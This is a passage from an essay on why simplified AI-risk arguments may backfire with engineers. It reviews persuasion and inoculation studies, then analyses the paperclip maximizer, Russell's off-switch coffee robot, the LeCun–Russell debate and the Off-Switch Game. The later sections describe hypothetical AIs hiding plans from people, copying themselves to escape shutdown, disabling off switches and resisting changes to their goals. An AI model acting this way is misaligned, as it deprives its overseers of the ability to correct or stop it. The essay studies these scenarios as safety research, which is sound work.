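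An experiment could test this by randomly assigning researchers to read nothing, a toy argument, or the same toy argument with a label. The calculation predicts that average belief in the conclusion would be about 20%, 10% and 22%, respectively. If Fernbach and Sloman are right instead, the label should make little difference, because readers would still be thinking about only one cause. Detecting a ten-point drop would take only about 30 people per group, compared with 330 for a three-point drop. The real drop may be smaller than predicted, since participants in the stick game lowered their belief much less than a fully suspicious judge should have.

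### Arguing back while listening

A listener can also lower their estimate because the argument makes them think of objections. The classic experiment is by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. They had 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri listen to a recording which argued that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating. They varied three things:

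- Half the students heard that the university might introduce the exam the following year, which would affect them, and half that it might do so in ten years.
- Half heard that the recording was based on a report by a class at a local high school, and half that the report came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education.
- Half heard strong arguments, with statistics from other universities, and half heard weak ones that relied on quotations, opinions and examples. One weak argument was that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

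Another 18 students gave their opinion of the exam without hearing a recording. The table shows each group's average attitude. Higher numbers are more favorable, and one unit is roughly one standard deviation.

| When the exam might start | Source | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | −0.38 |
| Next year | High school class | 0.61 | −0.58 |
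| In ten years | Carnegie Commission | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| In ten years | High school class | −0.12 | −0.64 |
| (No recording) | | −0.18 | −0.18 |

Students with something at stake responded to the arguments and largely ignored the source, while students with nothing at stake did roughly the opposite. An engineer whose work is under discussion probably resembles the first group, and so would pay more attention to the quality of an argument about AI risk than to its source.

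Students who expected the exam next year were less favorable toward it after hearing the weak arguments than students who heard nothing. But Petty and colleagues found that neither of these drops was statistically significant. With about 18 students in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only drops of around 0.9 or more, and the larger of the two was 0.4. They also collected the comparison group's data about two years later, at the request of the journal's reviewers. So the experiment clearly shows that weak arguments persuade involved people less than strong ones, but it gives only slight evidence that weak arguments can backfire.

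Petty and colleagues chose their weak arguments by testing a pool of arguments on other people beforehand and keeping the ones that mostly provoked counterarguments. That was reasonable for their purpose, but the experiment therefore doesn't show which explanations of AI risk will provoke counterarguments from engineers. Someone would have to test the explanations on engineers first. An argument that seems strong to a psychology student may be easy for a machine learning researcher to rebut, and the reverse is possible too.

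A later meta-analysis, *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (Johnson and Eagly, 1989), distinguished people who care about an issue because of what might happen to them from people who care because of their values. When outcomes were at stake, involved people were more persuaded by strong arguments than uninvolved people were, and less persuaded by weak ones, though the result for weak arguments was less consistent. People whose values were at stake were harder to persuade than uninvolved people. An AI researcher could be involved in either way. One who worries that a pause would end their project may weigh a good argument fairly, while one who has spent twenty years believing that AI is good for humanity may resist good arguments as well as weak ones. The meta-analysis compared more involved people with less involved people, so it doesn't show that anyone's belief fell below where it started.

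For experts, prior knowledge may matter more than how much they care. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation, calls the earlier results "somewhat unstable" and proposes that having something at stake makes people evaluate arguments fairly only when they know little about the topic. Its two experiments found some support for fair evaluation. In *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) report that people who could recall relevant information used it to criticize a message they disagreed with, and the message had little effect on them. People who could recall little were more likely to agree with it.

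This is a resistance effect, because the knowledgeable people barely changed their views. The finding also concerns ordinary differences in how much people can recall about an issue, not differences between engineers and the public. Still, it suggests why a toy argument might work on the public but not on engineers, who know more that they can use to object. Adding the toy argument to a good one may also do harm. Experiments on whether weak arguments dilute strong ones have produced conflicting results, but in at least some of them the weak arguments made the whole message less persuasive.

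### Inoculation

A toy argument could also prepare the engineer to resist a better one later. In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire compared this effect to vaccination. A person who has never heard a belief attacked is badly prepared to defend it, and meeting a weakened attack could help them resist a strong one, much as a weakened virus prepares the body for a real infection. Here the belief is the engineer's view that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, with the toy argument as the weakened attack and the careful paper as the strong one.

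McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, gave 168 students passages about beliefs that almost nobody questioned, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Students rated their agreement at 12.44 on a 15-point scale without any attack on the belief, and at 9.94 after reading a strong attack. Some students first read two objections to the belief with detailed refutations of both. When the strong attack then used the same two objections, their agreement was 12.16, so the preparation had prevented almost all of the drop.

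When the attack used new objections, agreement was 9.96, so the preparation had done nothing. (McGuire cites other experiments in which it gave some protection against new objections, but less than against the old ones.) This is reassuring for anyone with a good argument that differs from the toy version, because an engineer who has learned why the argument about smarter animals fails may be no better prepared to resist a paper about how training can produce misaligned goals. Resistance is more likely when the careful paper opens by repeating the toy argument.

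Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated McGuire's first experiment with 679 Dutch students and two beliefs, about the value of antibiotics and about investing in education. The strong attack came two to seven days after the preparation. It lowered agreement by 1.40 points among students who had read refuted objections, 2.22 among those who had read nothing, and 2.40 among those who had read only arguments in favor of the belief. For antibiotics alone, the difference between the prepared students and those who had read nothing could easily have been chance. Fransen and colleagues also cite a 2010 meta-analysis that found an overall benefit from inoculation, although some of its studies found none.

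Preparation blocked 37% of the attack's effect in this replication. If a toy argument and its rebuttal blocked the same share of a careful paper's effect, a paper that would have raised an engineer's estimate from 5% to 12% would raise it to only about 9%. This is still backfire, because the estimate rises less than it would have without the toy argument, but inoculation doesn't push people below where they started.

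A questionnaire given right after the toy argument could even make it look effective when it had backfired. In both experiments, students who had just read the refuted objections agreed slightly less with the original belief than students who had read nothing, although the differences were small enough to be chance. An engineer who has just read a toy argument and its rebuttal might likewise be a little more worried about AI that day but harder to convince a week later.

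Both experiments also tested only students, on beliefs they had rarely had to defend. Fransen and colleagues excluded the 188 people who scored below 10 out of 15. AI researchers' confidence that AI won't cause a catastrophe is not such a truism, because their estimates vary widely and most of them have heard someone argue the opposite.

The biggest difference is that both McGuire and Fransen et al. supplied a refutation with every objection, whereas a friend who gives an engineer a toy argument doesn't explain what is wrong with it. So these experiments don't show that a weak argument is enough to inoculate anyone, and there is some evidence that it isn't. Tormala and Petty (2002), in *What doesn't kill me makes me stronger*, found that people who resisted an attack on their opinion became more certain of it if they believed the attack was strong, but their certainty didn't change if they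 believed it was weak. Follow-up experiments found this gain in certainty only when the message came from an expert source, and mainly when people had thought carefully about it.

An engineer who dismisses an argument as silly should therefore not become more confident that AI is safe. The concern is an engineer who believes they have just refuted a leading researcher's best argument. Labeling the argument as a simplification might help here too, since the engineer would know they had refuted only the short version.

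Engineers often get the rebuttal from somewhere else, as they would from the AI Impacts list or from the moderator at the Harvard event, but they can also supply it themselves. Quereshi and Strauss (1980), in *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion*, extended inoculation from truisms to a disputed belief. They thought people would have to defend the belief to become resistant, so they had participants defend it in a group discussion, and the results supported their main hypothesis. A group discussion is closer to an engineer arguing with a friend over dinner than to one reading an essay alone, so a toy argument may do more lasting damage in conversation than in writing.

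## What happens when experts meet an oversimplified model?

Engineers and scientists accept many simplifications. Astronomers don't object, for example, when physicists calculate the Earth's orbit as if the Sun and the Earth were alone in space. But some of Field's experts responded with contempt to an argument that extrapolated from a graph. An expert's reaction probably depends on what they think the simplification claims, and on whether anyone can restore the missing details and see what changes.

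### What toy models are for

Scientists know that toy models are literally false. In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) ask how anyone can learn about the world from them. Their answer depends on whether the model is based on a well-tested theory.

The model of the Sun and one planet is based on Newtonian mechanics. An astronomer who objects that it leaves out Jupiter is right, but anyone can use Newton's laws to add Jupiter and calculate how much the Earth's orbit changes. It doesn't change much, so the model gives a how-actually explanation, meaning an approximately true account of why the orbit is roughly an ellipse.

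Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation has no such theory behind it. Schelling scattered agents of two colors at random over a grid and had each agent move if fewer than about 30% of its neighbors shared its color. After a few rounds, the grid had separated into blocks of one color. The model leaves out income, education, and any limits on agents' ability to move. Sociologists have no tested theory of cities they could use to add these factors or predict their effects.

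Reutlinger and colleagues read Schelling's model as a how-possibly explanation, an account of how something could happen. Schelling showed that segregation can arise among people who don't hold strongly racist attitudes and would even prefer mixed neighborhoods. A reader who takes the model for a history of Chicago will correctly find it false, because the people of Chicago never started out scattered at random. But that doesn't refute Schelling's point about how segregation can arise.

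Philosophers disagree about this reading. Nguyen argues in *It's not a game* (2019) that toy models can represent the world accurately if people interpret them appropriately, and that they merely trade precision for generality. On either view, a listener who doesn't know how to interpret the model will misunderstand it.

Many toy arguments about AI work better as accounts of how something could happen than as predictions. In one such story, an AI system copies itself to another server so that nobody can turn it off. This illustrates how a system could resist being turned off without hatred or a survival instinct, simply because it can't finish its task while it is off. As a prediction, the story has many gaps. An engineer will ask who gave the system access to the other server, why nobody noticed hundreds of gigabytes leaving the network, and how training produced such a single-minded goal.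 These are good questions about what will happen, but they don't refute the claim that a system could resist being turned off for this reason.

However, the how-possibly claim is also much weaker. Most AI researchers already accept that a catastrophe is possible. If a speaker tells them a story about AI catastrophe, they may reasonably assume that the speaker thinks something like it is likely, since otherwise there would be little reason to tell it. A speaker who wants to raise researchers' estimates of the risk needs them to take the story as evidence about likelihood, so it would be unfair to answer every objection with "I only meant that it could happen."

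A how-possibly explanation can still be useful to someone who already accepts the possibility. *How to Explain How-Possibly* distinguishes showing that something is possible from explaining how it is possible, and counts the explanation as the greater achievement. Tim van Erven objected that the AI Impacts survey named no mechanism, and a story that supplies one at least gives researchers like him something to examine. But it is hard to say how useful such a story is, because people can invent a possible mechanism for almost anything. In *How-possibly explanations in economics*, Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien (2021) say that how to assess these explanations is an open question.

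### When the analogy replaces the subject

Even an audience that accepts a simplification can come away with the wrong idea. In *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988) trace many of the errors they found among medical students to analogies that had at first made a subject easier. They list eight ways this can happen, and their most detailed case is about heart failure.

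If you stretch a single fiber of skeletal muscle in a laboratory, it pulls harder up to a point, then less as you stretch it further. The heart pumps out more blood the more it fills before a beat, until its output levels off. Because the two graphs have the same shape up to this point and the heart is made of muscle, many students assume that the heart's output also falls as it fills further.

From this, students conclude that a heart fails because it stretches too far and pumps less, so blood accumulates in it and stretches it further. They compare the failing heart to a saggy, overstretched balloon. The theory seems right because failing hearts do get bigger, but it reverses cause and effect. In a living body, physical limits stop the fibers from ever stretching that far. The heart weakens because the biochemical processes that activate its muscle break down, and it enlarges as a result.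 Spiro and colleagues found the same error among some physicians and in some medical textbooks, and they suggest comparing the failing heart to a dying car battery instead.

Students mostly came up with the muscle analogy themselves, but teachers supplied others, such as comparing blood vessels to household plumbing. This comparison works well for explaining how a narrow vessel resists flow. But blood vessels also stretch, and the heart pumps in beats, and both affect the flow in ways that have no counterpart in a rigid pipe. Students know that blood vessels aren't rigid, and most have been taught the full account, but they still tend to ignore the other effects or reinterpret them as kinds of resistance.

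Spiro and colleagues conclude that warning students about an analogy's limits isn't enough, because over time they remember the analogy and forget the warning. Labeling a toy argument as a simplification may have the same problem. The label might persuade an engineer that the speaker has a better argument, but a year later the engineer may remember only the toy argument.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. The errors turned up in studies of other questions, and the report doesn't include the number of students who made each one. No comparison group was taught without the analogies, so some students might have made the same mistakes anyway. Gray and Holyoak (2021) are more optimistic. They argue that comparing a cell to a restaurant kitchen can be valuable if the instructor recognizes the comparison's shortcomings, even obvious ones such as the fact that kitchens don't reproduce by dividing.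 The two views are compatible, since Spiro and colleagues also recommend analogies for beginners. They worry about students who have to get the details right later.

Spiro and colleagues propose correcting one analogy with another. Textbooks often compare a muscle fiber to a rowing crew, because it contracts when many tiny arms pull on a neighboring structure. They start with this comparison and add an analogy for each thing the previous ones got wrong or left out.

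| Analogy | What it gets right | What it still gets wrong or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A rowing crew | Many small arms move back and forth against resistance | All the arms seem to pull at once and in one direction |
| Two crews facing each other in one boat | The arms pull toward the middle | Oars slip through water, while the real arms attach to something |
| A turnbuckle (a threaded sleeve that draws two rods together) | Attached parts move toward the middle, and only so far | It has no individual arms |
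| Finger cuffs (a woven tube that tightens when pulled) | The fiber gets thinner as it lengthens, and has a maximum length | Nothing in it produces force |
| A galley where someone calls out which rowers should pull | Only some of the arms pull at any one time | It doesn't explain where the rowers get their energy |

The student then learns to superimpose these images and bring forward whichever one fits the question. Spiro and colleagues had not finished any formal experiments on this technique when they wrote the report, and their evidence that it works came from informal use.

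Using several analogies might also work less well on a skeptic. Medical students trust their teachers and have an exam to pass, so they will put up with five imperfect analogies. An engineer who is looking for flaws could treat each new analogy about AI as one more thing to refute, and in some experiments adding weak arguments made a message less persuasive. The analogies would have to correct each other, as the turnbuckle analogy corrects the rowing one, instead of just adding support for the same conclusion.

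The students' mistake is also nearly the opposite of the engineer's reaction. They believed an analogy too readily, whereas an engineer may reject the argument from smarter animals at once. But both could be equating the subject with its simplest version. Someone who rejected that argument five years ago and has heard nothing since may believe it is the whole case for AI risk. Rejecting it was not a mistake, but that person now misunderstands what other people believe. Nobody has measured how common this is.

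### When extra help gets in the way

Explanations that help beginners can make experts learn less. *The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) named this pattern and reviewed experiments in which teaching techniques that were highly effective with inexperienced learners stopped working, or did harm, with more experienced ones.

Slava Kalyuga, a co-author of that review, explains the effect through working memory, which can hold only a few new items at a time. Beginners without guidance have to search for the answer by trial and error, which uses up this capacity. Experts already have the knowledge in long-term memory, so if they also get detailed guidance, they have to compare it with what they know, and this takes effort that could have gone into learning something new. Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (2007)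 adds that experts' well-developed mental models may conflict with the ones in the teaching materials, and that reconciling them could also overload working memory.

The newest meta-analysis (Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, 2025) covers 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants, according to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between learners who got more support and those who got less. The last column is a conversion that assumes normally distributed scores.

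| Prior knowledge | Effect of more support | Share of less-supported learners whom the average supported learner outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | +0.505 | 69% |
| High | −0.428 | 33% |

These are medium-sized effects, and the harm to knowledgeable learners is nearly as large as the benefit to beginners. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. But individual studies don't all agree. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples*, a study of primary school students, calls earlier findings contradictory and cites research in which worked examples were particularly effective for students who already knew more.

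The effect of about 0.4 standard deviations in these experiments may not apply to experts hearing simple explanations of AI risk. The experiments measured how much people learned, not what they believed or whether they wanted to hear more. The knowledgeable learners were also rarely experts in the ordinary sense. Kalyuga uses the word so narrowly that a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper.

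The most important reason is that a worked example adds steps an expert could have filled in, while a toy argument leaves out steps an expert considers essential. The closest match to these experiments would be a speaker who spends ten minutes correctly explaining gradient descent to someone who trains language models for a living. The listener might be bored and learn less from the rest of the talk, but would have nothing to object to.

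The same person can also be an expert on one step of an argument and a beginner on the next. Someone who understands training well may barely know the term "instrumental convergence", like most of Field's experts. The research on expertise reversal suggests giving such a listener less help with training and more with instrumental convergence.

### The blanket and the physicist

In a well-documented case from climate science, an expert rejected, for good reasons, the simplification that carbon dioxide acts like a blanket. In this model, sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground, which gives off infrared radiation, and carbon dioxide absorbs some of it before it can escape. More carbon dioxide makes a thicker blanket, so the Earth gets warmer.

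Around 1900, the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström disputed the idea that adding carbon dioxide to the air warms the Earth the way a thicker blanket would. His assistant had sent infrared radiation through a tube of carbon dioxide and found that removing a third of the gas barely changed how much got through. Carbon dioxide absorbs only certain wavelengths, and the gas already in the air seemed to absorb nearly everything at those wavelengths. Water vapor also absorbs many of them. If the blanket already stops all the radiation it can, making it thicker should do nothing.

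This is a good objection, and its main premise is largely true. Near the center of carbon dioxide's strongest absorption band, at a wavelength of 15 micrometers, air close to the ground absorbs most of the radiation within tens of meters. The objection is about the share of the ground's radiation that the air absorbs, which is exactly what warming seems to depend on in the simple picture. If warming depended only on that share, Ångström would have been right. Many scientists accepted the argument for decades.

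After the air absorbs the radiation, it warms up and gives off infrared radiation of its own, both upward and downward. The Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts of sunlight per square meter, and to keep a steady temperature, it has to send the same amount back to space. If the atmosphere were a single layer that let sunlight through but absorbed all infrared, that layer would have to send 240 watts up to space, so it would also send 240 watts down. The ground would then receive 480 watts and would warm until it gave off that much.

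A second layer above the first receives no radiation from the ground at all, because the first layer has already absorbed everything. But it still warms the ground:

| Layers | Share of the ground's infrared absorbed | Watts per square meter reaching the ground | Ground temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 240 | −18 °C |
| 1 | 100% | 480 | 30 °C |
| 2 | 100% | 720 | 62 °C |

Going from one layer to two leaves the absorbed share at 100% and raises the temperature by 32 degrees. So complete absorption doesn't put a limit on warming. (The real average is about 15 °C, because some infrared wavelengths pass straight through the air and because rising air also carries heat away from the ground.)

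The real atmosphere has no separate layers. At each wavelength that carbon dioxide absorbs, radiation escapes to space mainly from the height where too little of the gas remains above to stop it. Adding carbon dioxide raises this height. Air in the lower atmosphere gets about 6.5 °C colder with each kilometer of altitude, and colder air gives off less radiation, so the Earth loses less energy than it receives. It then warms until the two balance again.

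The change in height is surprisingly small. Averaged over all wavelengths, the Earth radiates like an object at 255 kelvins (−18 °C), which is the temperature of the air about 5 km up. Doubling the carbon dioxide reduces the outgoing radiation by roughly 3.7 watts per square meter. The corresponding rise in the average emission height is

$$\Delta z = \frac{\Delta F}{4\sigma T^3\,\Gamma} \approx \frac{3.7}{3.76 \times 6.5} \approx 0.15 \text{ km},$$

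where $\Delta F$ is the lost radiation, $\sigma$ is the constant that relates temperature to radiation, $T$ is 255 kelvins and $\Gamma$ is the 6.5 degrees per kilometer. Air 150 meters higher is about 1 °C colder, so the Earth has to warm by about 1 °C to make up for it. Other changes, such as the extra water vapor that warmer air holds, then add to this.

A careful physicist could object again. Near the center of the band, radiation escapes from the stratosphere, where air gets warmer with height. Raising the emission height there doesn't reduce the outgoing radiation and may increase it. So the account of a higher, colder layer is also a simplification, and it fails at the wavelengths where carbon dioxide absorbs most strongly.

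The edges of the band provide the rest of the answer. Physicists label infrared radiation by wavenumber, the number of waves per centimeter, and the center of the band is at 667. Moving away from the center, absorption doesn't stop suddenly but falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 10 units. However much carbon dioxide there is, at some point on each side the air is only partly transparent. Doubling the gas moves that point outward by $10 \ln 2$, or about 7 units. In the newly blocked strips, space no longer receives radiation from the warm ground (0.41 watts per square meter for each unit) and instead receives it from air at about −53 °C (0.14 watts). The loss is

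$$2 \times 10 \ln 2 \times (0.41 - 0.14) \approx 3.7 \text{ watts per square meter.}$$

This is the same loss as before, calculated from the spectrum instead of from the average height. The close match is partly luck, because the estimate ignores clouds and water vapor. Ångström was right that the center of the band is saturated. As a result, each doubling of carbon dioxide only pushes the edges out by the same 7 units, and the second hundred parts per million cause less warming than the first.

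Ångström's objection failed because the tube experiment measured how much radiation the gas absorbs, while the warming depends on where radiation finally escapes. The explanation that answers it has features that would be useful elsewhere. It starts from the premise that absorption near the center of the band is saturated, then adds height, which the blanket picture left out, and the shape of the band. It also makes a new, testable prediction that the stratosphere should cool while the air below it warms. Scientists have since measured both, although ozone loss caused part of the cooling.

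Answering an expert's objection means adding the missing variable, not every detail. A full climate simulation would be far more realistic, but it wouldn't help most people understand the answer. Similarly, Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that any researcher can grasp as a whole a model of unemployment in Stockholm that has 87,924 agents based on real demographic data.

A better metaphor would not have helped Ångström, and neither would a list of scientists who disagreed or a reminder that the blanket is only an analogy. Similarly, when an engineer says of an AI "we can always turn it off," repeating that the AI would be very intelligent doesn't answer the objection. An answer would have to add something the engineer left out, such as whether anyone would notice a reason to turn the system off while they still could.

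### Why AI risk is a harder case

The blanket picture had a tested theory behind it. For reasons unrelated to the climate, physicists had studied how gases absorb and emit radiation, and they could check each step in a laboratory. The detailed calculation came only in the 1950s, when the physicist Gilbert Plass used early computers to work through the absorption band, but it gave an answer that Ångström's side would have had to accept.

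The toy arguments for AI risk are more like Schelling's grid than the orbit of the Earth, because they have no comparable theory to support them. If an engineer complains that the argument from smarter animals leaves out gradient descent, nobody can add it and calculate how the conclusion changes. The missing detail could make the argument stronger or weaker.

The blanket picture of the greenhouse effect also turned out to be roughly right, but not every simple picture does. The picture of heart failure as an overstretched balloon is just as easy to understand, and the fuller account shows that it gets the cause wrong. In 1900, nobody could have known whether the blanket picture was roughly right without doing the physics. An engineer who raises an unanswered objection to AI risk is therefore in Ångström's position, not that of someone who repeats his argument today.

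Researchers can improve a toy model by comparing it with data, even if no theory lies behind it. Reutlinger and colleagues describe a model of incomes in which pairs of people meet, pool all their money and divide it at random. A later version let people hold back some savings and matched real income data more closely, though no economic theory had dictated the change. Researchers could find out what the argument from smarter animals leaves out in the same way, by training AI systems under different conditions and observing which ones resist being turned off.

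## Which thought experiments and analogies do technical readers reject?

Technically trained critics have written detailed objections to several famous thought experiments, including a machine that makes paperclips and a robot that fetches coffee. Some objections work against the argument itself, while others work only against a popular retelling or are about the people who repeat it. The objections show what the critics found unconvincing, but not whether the arguments backfired, because nobody measured what the critics believed before they heard the arguments.

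### The paperclip maximizer

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that is far more intelligent than any human and has only one goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists every attempt to change this goal, and it turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories, though it has no hostility toward people. Bostrom argued that artificial minds need not share human motives, and that well-meaning programmers could produce such a machine by making a big mistake in designing its goals.

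Bostrom warned readers that the paper was only a "cartoonish sketch", but the story has spread without the warning. Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*, a repost of a 2016 Economist article, calls the scenario "apparently silly" before mentioning its serious purpose. In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on the site Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski told another version, in which the machine runs a paperclip factory, becomes sentient and kills everyone for the iron in their blood.

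None of those details is in Bostrom's paper, and an engineer can check the last one. A human body contains about 4 grams of iron, so eight billion people contain about 32,000 tonnes, and the world's steelworks produce that much steel in roughly nine minutes.

Technical readers most often object to the version of the paperclip story in which the machine takes a request for paperclips too literally. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* recounts a public debate in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made the same objection to a similar story, where an AI fixes climate change by eliminating the people who cause the emissions. She said that a machine smarter than humans in every respect would surely have the common sense to know why we asked.

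Bostrom had already assumed that a superintelligence could work out what we meant by a request, and in his 2003 paper he even suggested asking it to do so. In his account, the problem starts earlier, when the programmers choose the machine's top goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had yet another lesson in mind for the paperclip maximizer. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, he has said it was about a machine that ends up with a goal its makers did not intend and that looks arbitrary to humans. The entry now uses the example of microscopic squiggles, which nobody would ask a machine to make.

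| Version | Where the goal comes from | Would understanding people prevent the disaster? |
|---|---|---|
| Popular retelling | Someone asks for paperclips | Yes, if the machine aims to do what people mean |
| Bostrom | Programmers make a mistake in the goal system | No, the machine already has the wrong goal |
| Yudkowsky | The machine's internal processes settle on a goal nobody chose | No, for the same reason |

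In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky defines the machine as an agent that outputs whichever action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. The definition includes no request that the machine could misunderstand.

The reason understanding an aim differs from having it is easiest to see in the standard formula for a rational choice:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

The machine picks the action $a$ with the best average outcome. $P(o \mid a)$ is how likely it thinks outcome $o$ is after that action, and $U(o)$ is how highly it ranks that outcome. Knowledge of what people want is knowledge about the world, so it improves $P$ but does not change $U$.

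Suppose $U$ counts paperclips. An open plan would make a million if nobody interfered, and a slower, hidden plan would make 500,000. A machine with no model of people doesn't account for interference, so it chooses the open plan. A machine that can model people predicts a 99% chance that they would stop the open plan, so that plan would make 10,000 paperclips on average. If people would notice and stop the hidden plan only 10% of the time, it would make 450,000 on average, so this machine chooses the hidden plan.

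Even so, language models have strengthened Mitchell's objection. A chatbot told to get as many paperclips as it can will probably ask how many you need. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of the stick game) discusses whether people at MIRI should now expect alignment to be easier, given that GPT-4 seemed to follow directions and respect moral limits fairly well. Barnett argues that someone has to specify which outcomes are good, and that a model that can already tell good outcomes from bad ones provides much of that specification. Barnett doesn't claim that people at MIRI thought AI would never understand human values.

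*The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* describes how this could work. Developers pause training once a network understands human concepts but before it is dangerously capable, then use a limited number of human judgments to steer it toward concepts it already has. This would fail if the machine's abilities grew too fast for anyone to intervene, because the developers would have to set its goal before it understood anything. Deep networks have so far learned more gradually, so the objection is partly right. But this method doesn't guarantee that the goal stays the same as the system keeps learning.

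So the objection defeats the story about a badly worded request, but not the claim that a very capable machine could have a worthless goal. That claim is only about what is possible. How likely such a goal is depends on what training tends to produce, which the story leaves out.

### The robot that can't fetch coffee

Stuart Russell uses the example of a coffee-fetching robot to argue that a machine could resist being switched off even if nobody programmed it with a survival instinct, as some people argue would be necessary. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so its task alone gives it a reason to resist.

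Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and no reward for anything else. There is a 0.1 chance that someone will switch it off before it gets the coffee. If it leaves its off switch alone, its expected reward is 0.9. If it disables the switch first, its expected reward is 1. A robot that always chooses the higher expected reward will disable the switch, even though it has no fear of death.

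The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends on assuming that the robot's reward is fixed, that it loses no reward by disabling the switch, and that it plans ahead. The table shows what happens when some details change.

| Change to the problem | Expected reward if the switch keeps working | Expected reward if the robot prevents shutdown | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9 | 1 | Disable the switch |
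| Disabling the switch costs 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Leave it alone |
| The designers subtract 0.5 for disabling the switch | 0.9 | 0.5 | Leave it alone |
| As above, but the robot can also lock the door for free | 0.9 | 1 | Lock the door |
| Coffee every day for a year, with a 0.1 chance each day of permanent shutdown | 9 | 365 | Disable the switch |

Russell has said that a robot like this will prevent its own shutdown no matter how unlikely shutdown is. That is true only if the robot loses nothing by doing so. If the chance of shutdown is 0.001 and disabling the switch would sacrifice 0.002 of the value of completing its task, the robot will leave the switch alone.

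In September 2019, Russell argued about this on Facebook with Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published an article arguing that intelligence doesn't by itself create a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a toy problem in which the robot can press a button that switches off the human, and said nobody could dispute its conclusion because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

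LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. He said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, and that they could add new terms to the objective later. He added that people could physically attack the machine or build a second one just to stop it. He compared Russell's argument to warning that cars without brakes would kill people, when no manufacturer would leave out the brakes.

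The reply about finished coffee is right for a single cup but not for a robot that fetches coffee every day. Safeguards work if the designers think of every way the robot could prevent shutdown, including by using the door. The brakes comparison misses part of Russell's point, because a car gains nothing from losing its brakes, while this robot scores higher without its off switch. The robot also has a reason to resist new terms added later, because the chance that its owner will change its job to fetching tea lowers the expected amount of coffee, just as the chance of a shutdown does.

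Zador objected to the button that switches off the human in Russell's example. He argued that killing people is risky for a robot that isn't all-powerful, and that an all-powerful one would have endless alternatives, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is another outcome we want to avoid. But Russell had invited the objection, because his argument only needs a robot that disables its own off switch, and a robot that kills the human is easier to dispute.

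They also disagreed about a real case. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks when it saw the side effects, which he took as proof that competent companies fix their mistakes. Russell thought it proved that such companies do give powerful systems the wrong objective. Both readings are fair, but Facebook's engineers could fix the mistake because they could still change the objective. The coffee problem is about systems that would have a reason to stop them.

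By the end, LeCun suggested that both sides agreed people can't predict every consequence of an objective and must be able to update it. They still disagreed about the chance of accidentally building something powerful whose objective nobody could change. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not.

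Before the exchange, Russell had told Vanity Fair that people had explained the point to LeCun "in very simple terms". LeCun answered that he understood it but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world. A simpler explanation wouldn't have helped, because the dispute was about whether designers would include safeguards and whether the safeguards would work.

### What changes when the robot is unsure

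Russell had already helped to analyze a robot without a fixed reward in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately and bypass the off switch, propose the action and wait to see whether the human switches it off, or switch itself off, which has a payoff of 0.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that the human wants coffee and a 10% chance that coffee would do harm, perhaps because the human has a heart condition. Fetching the coffee is worth 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, so acting immediately is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the robot waits, a human who always chooses correctly will allow the coffee in the first case and stop the robot in the second, so waiting is worth 0.9 + 0 = 0.9.

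The chance of shutdown is still 0.1, as in Russell's problem, where shutdown had nothing to do with whether fetching coffee was a good idea. But here the human presses the switch only when the robot is about to do harm, so the robot does better by leaving the switch alone.

People make mistakes, though. Let $q$ be the robot's confidence that coffee is good, and let $e$ be the chance that the human makes the wrong decision in either case. Then

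$$\text{acting} = q - (1-q) = 2q - 1, \qquad \text{waiting} = q(1-e) - (1-q)e = q - e.$$

With these payoffs, waiting is better than acting when $e < 1 - q$, so the robot defers to the human only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 90% confident defers if the human's error rate is below 10%, and one that is 99% confident defers only if it is below 1%. A robot that is completely certain has a reason to disable the switch unless the human never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general result that agrees with this.

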